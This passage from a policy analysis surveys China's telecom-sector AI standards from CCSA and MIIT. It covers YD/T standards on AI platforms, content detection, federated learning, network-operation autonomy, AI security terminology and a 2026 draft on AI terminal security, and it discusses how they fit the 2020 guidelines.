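CCSA may have done AI work by 2021 despite its absence from the list, because CESI counted only standards from the domestic bodies described in the white paper. The list does include seven industry standards from the electronics sector (SJ/T), mostly for televisions and set-top boxes.

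AI chips are an example of what the list could miss. The list has three group standards from 2020 on testing deep learning chips, all from the electronics association. CAICT drafted an industry standard on benchmark tests for AI chips that came out in August 2021, a month after the white paper. That project must have been well advanced when CESI compiled its list.

### Telecom standards on AI

MIIT publishes telecom standards in batches, and three lists give a fair sample. *174项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025) covers standards numbered in 2023, *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025) covers those numbered in 2024, and *142项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026) covers those numbered in 2026. The last list has no approval or effective dates, so some of its standards may not have been in force when it appeared.

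The table below shows the main AI standards from these lists, together with YD/T 4087-2022, the standard on face recognition in phones. Each number ends with the year. None of the published descriptions cites the 2020 guidelines, so the right-hand column is an unofficial classification by subject.

| Standard | Title, shortened and translated | Part of the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| YD/T 4087-2022 | Security of face recognition on mobile terminals | H |
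| YD/T 4389-2023, 4390-2023 | AI servers and platforms: requirements, tests | C or A |
| YD/T 4392.1-2023 | AI development platforms: functions | C |
| YD/T 4393.1-2023, 4393.2-2023 | Virtual humans: framework, assessment | E |
| YD/T 4396.1-2023 to 4396.3-2023 | Content detection in text, images and video | E or H |
| YD/T 4985-2024 | Detection of altered images | H or E |
| YD/T 4987-2024 | Federated learning: requirements and tests | H or D |
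| YD/T 4405.7-2026 | Medical cloud computing: AI applications | G |
| YD/T 6959-2026, 6960-2026 | Networks in AI data centres: tests, requirements | B |
| YD/T 7008-2026, 7015-2026 to 7018-2026 | Levels of intelligence in network operation | No clear place |
| YD/T 7073-2026 | AI security governance: terms | H |

CESI's choices help with some of the doubtful cases. It put security requirements for fingerprint recognition under H but general specifications for fingerprint devices under E, so YD/T 4087-2022 would probably have gone under H as well. The planned standard on machine learning that protects private data is a precedent for also putting federated learning under H, since federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

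The lists don't name the committees that drafted these standards, and subject matter is only a rough guide to which committee was responsible. Standards on network operation fit TC7, CCSA's network management committee, and those on phones fit TC11. CCSA probably organised the drafting of the older standards, as it usually does for MIIT. This is less certain for the 2026 standards, because MIIT/TC1 now also works on standards that carry the telecom mark.

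Several of these standards are not specific to telecom. YD/T 4392.1-2023 covers the functions of an AI development platform in any sector, from data processing to building and deploying a model. A vendor's catalogue entry, *YD/T 4392.1-2023 English PDF*, listed it as valid in late 2025. YD/T 4405.7-2026 is for hospitals choosing AI applications and the companies that supply them.

Testing seems to explain part of this breadth. Eight of the standards on the 2023 list, including those on development platforms, virtual humans and content detection, are meant to guide outside organisations that evaluate products. CAICT does this kind of work, and it can use a test standard to certify products from any industry. CCSA (2025) reported in its August newsletter that it had authorised a CAICT institute to test databases against published standards, and that 20 products from 16 companies had passed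 in the first half of the year.

Running networks is much closer to CCSA's traditional work. Judging by their titles, 17 of the 142 standards on the 2026 list deal with running networks more intelligently. Six define levels of intelligence or ways to assess them. YD/T 7008-2026, for example, applies such levels to saving energy in 5G radio networks and to building, maintaining and optimising the 5G core. YD/T 7018-2026 describes how to score an IP network. Others among the 17 cover knowledge graphs, which store facts about a network and the links between them, and the management of machine learning models that operators use.

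This work continued in 2025. In its June newsletter, CCSA (2025) described a workshop that TC7 held in April with a group from ETSI, the European telecom standards institute. The participants discussed how AI agents and large models could help a network reach level 4 on the industry's scale of autonomy, and how to measure whether it had. CCSA's wireless committee, TC5, had also set up a subgroup on communication networks for agents. Its workshop on robots in July drew more than 60 experts, who were still debating which uses would come first and which protocols to choose.

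Part G of the guidelines has no entry for telecom, so standards on running networks have to be classified under general testing or left out of the system. Counting standards by category would therefore understate the telecom sector's AI work in network operation, where it is strongest.

CCSA's own group standards are harder to trace because its newsletters usually report totals and subjects without giving the standards' numbers. By June 2025, CCSA had published 15 group standards and 3 industry standards on databases. One of the 18 sets requirements for vector databases, which store text or images as lists of numbers so that a program can search them by similarity. Language models often retrieve information from such databases. According to CCSA, its working group on internet advertising, whose subjects include AI marketing, had published 21 standards by September 2025 and was preparing 11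 more.

In May 2025 CCSA's technical management committee approved 60 proposals for new group standards from ten named committees and groups and from the secretariat. TC602, the committee for promoting AI technology and standards, was not among the ten, although some of the secretariat's proposals may have started there. That fits SESEC's description of TC602 as a place for early research.

### Security standards

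YD/T 4087-2022 has the longest traceable history of the security standards in the table. It probably grew out of the CCSA research on face recognition that TC260 noted in 2019, in which case the work began before the 2020 guidelines.

The standard combines a threat analysis and requirements with tests and a grading scheme. For example, one threat to face recognition is that someone unlocks a phone with a photograph of its owner. A tester would try this on a sample phone and record whether it unlocked. This test is illustrative, since the standard's public summary gives no individual tests or pass marks. The standard applies to any mobile terminal with face recognition, and makers of other devices can use it for reference, according to *YD/T 4087-2022 English PDF*.

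The descriptions of the three standards on content detection, YD/T 4396.1-2023 to 4396.3-2023, give more detail about testing. The standards apply to services that screen text, images or video. An outside evaluator checks the system's basic information, maturity and service quality by reviewing documents and running technical tests on the system customers actually use, not on a copy set up for the test. The standards assess tools for policing content, whereas part H of the guidelines mainly covers the security of AI itself, so they would belong there only on a broad reading.

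A similar doubt applies to YD/T 4985-2024, which sets requirements and matching tests for technology that detects altered images in telecom networks and on the internet. A detector may use AI, and the altered image may come from an AI system, but the description doesn't require either. YD/T 4987-2024, on federated learning, fits part H better because it covers a method of training models that keeps each participant's data in place. It also includes both requirements and tests.

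YD/T 7073-2026 matches the guidelines most clearly. It defines basic terms for AI security and governance, as well as terms for AI's own security, the security problems AI causes, and security in AI applications. This is almost exactly the subject of HAA, the basic security entry in the guidelines. But the standard came more than five years after the guidelines, and after MIIT had replaced them, so the match in subject does not show that it was based on the 2020 plan.

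The standard may also be broader than the 2023 measures allow, since they bar industry standards from spanning several industries. According to its description, it applies to the development, deployment, operation, supervision and management of AI, with no limit to telecom. MIIT could answer that AI is now a separate industry that it oversees, as the title of its 2024 guidelines implies. Even so, MIIT would have to withdraw the standard if TC260 produced a national one for the same terms.

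CCSA's next known AI security standard is for phones and other devices that run AI themselves. Its terminal working group, part of TC11, discussed a draft in Yichang on 15 April 2026. CAICT (2026), whose terminal laboratory wrote the draft, gives the English title as "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance and Artificial Intelligence Terminal Security Technical Requirements". The "and" is probably a mistranslation. The Chinese title of YD/T 7073-2026 has three parts, 人工智能 安全治理 术语 ("artificial intelligence, security governance, terms"). The draft's title appears to follow the same pattern. If so, the two standards belong to one series, and a better translation would be "Artificial intelligence: security governance: technical requirements for AI terminal security".

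The draft is much more specific to modern AI than the face recognition standard. It covers the security of models, agents, the operating environment and data. Its requirements include:

- controls on fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on the device itself;
- identity checks and access control for agents;
- isolation of the chips that speed up AI calculations;
- protection of data from collection to deletion;
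- compliance of the content that the device generates.

Companies including Honor, OPPO, vivo, ZTE, Apple, Samsung and Tencent commented on the definitions of terms, the need to allow for different technical designs, and the balance between security and ease of use. They also asked who is responsible for each security function. An AI phone may combine one company's hardware, another's model and a third's apps, so a rule on access control is of little use until it is clear who has to apply it.

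They were also concerned about consistency with other standards. TC260's proposed mandatory standard for agents would also cover agents on phones, so a phone maker could face voluntary requirements from one committee and binding requirements from another for the same function. In April 2026 the CCSA text was a draft for comments and still needed technical review and MIIT's approval.

TC8, CCSA's committee for network and data security, is also busy, but its AI output is harder to determine. CCSA (2025) reported in its December newsletter that the committee, meeting in Suzhou in November 2025, examined more than a hundred drafts, accepted more than 30 new projects and moved nearly 20 standards towards approval. The newsletter lists no AI security standard among the drafts, so these totals don't show how much of the work concerned AI. A vice chairman from China Telecom's security company gave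 a talk at the meeting on AI risks, from computing infrastructure to finished software. CCSA (2025) also mentioned in its September newsletter that delegates had presented a Chinese paper on a framework for governing AI security to their Japanese and Korean counterparts in August 2025, though the paper was a contribution to an exchange of views rather than a draft standard.

### Ethics and large models

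None of the 142 standards on the 2026 list is about either ethics or the security of large models. The standards from 2022 to 2024 in the table don't fill either gap. YD/T 7073-2026, a glossary of AI governance, comes closest to ethics because it may well define terms such as fairness. But a definition of fairness doesn't include a method for achieving it or testing for it. The draft for AI terminals would apply to models on phones, including any large models that can run on them. Its requirement on generated content concerns compliance more than ethics.

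A telecom standard on either subject could still exist outside these lists. More than 950 serial numbers separate YD/T 6116.1-2024, the standard on connecting computing power, from YD/T 7073-2026. The new serial numbers on the 2026 list run only from 6949 to 7073, so most of the standards numbered in between are in other batches. A CCSA group standard could also cover either subject, especially large models, because the association can issue group standards without waiting for a place on MIIT's plan.
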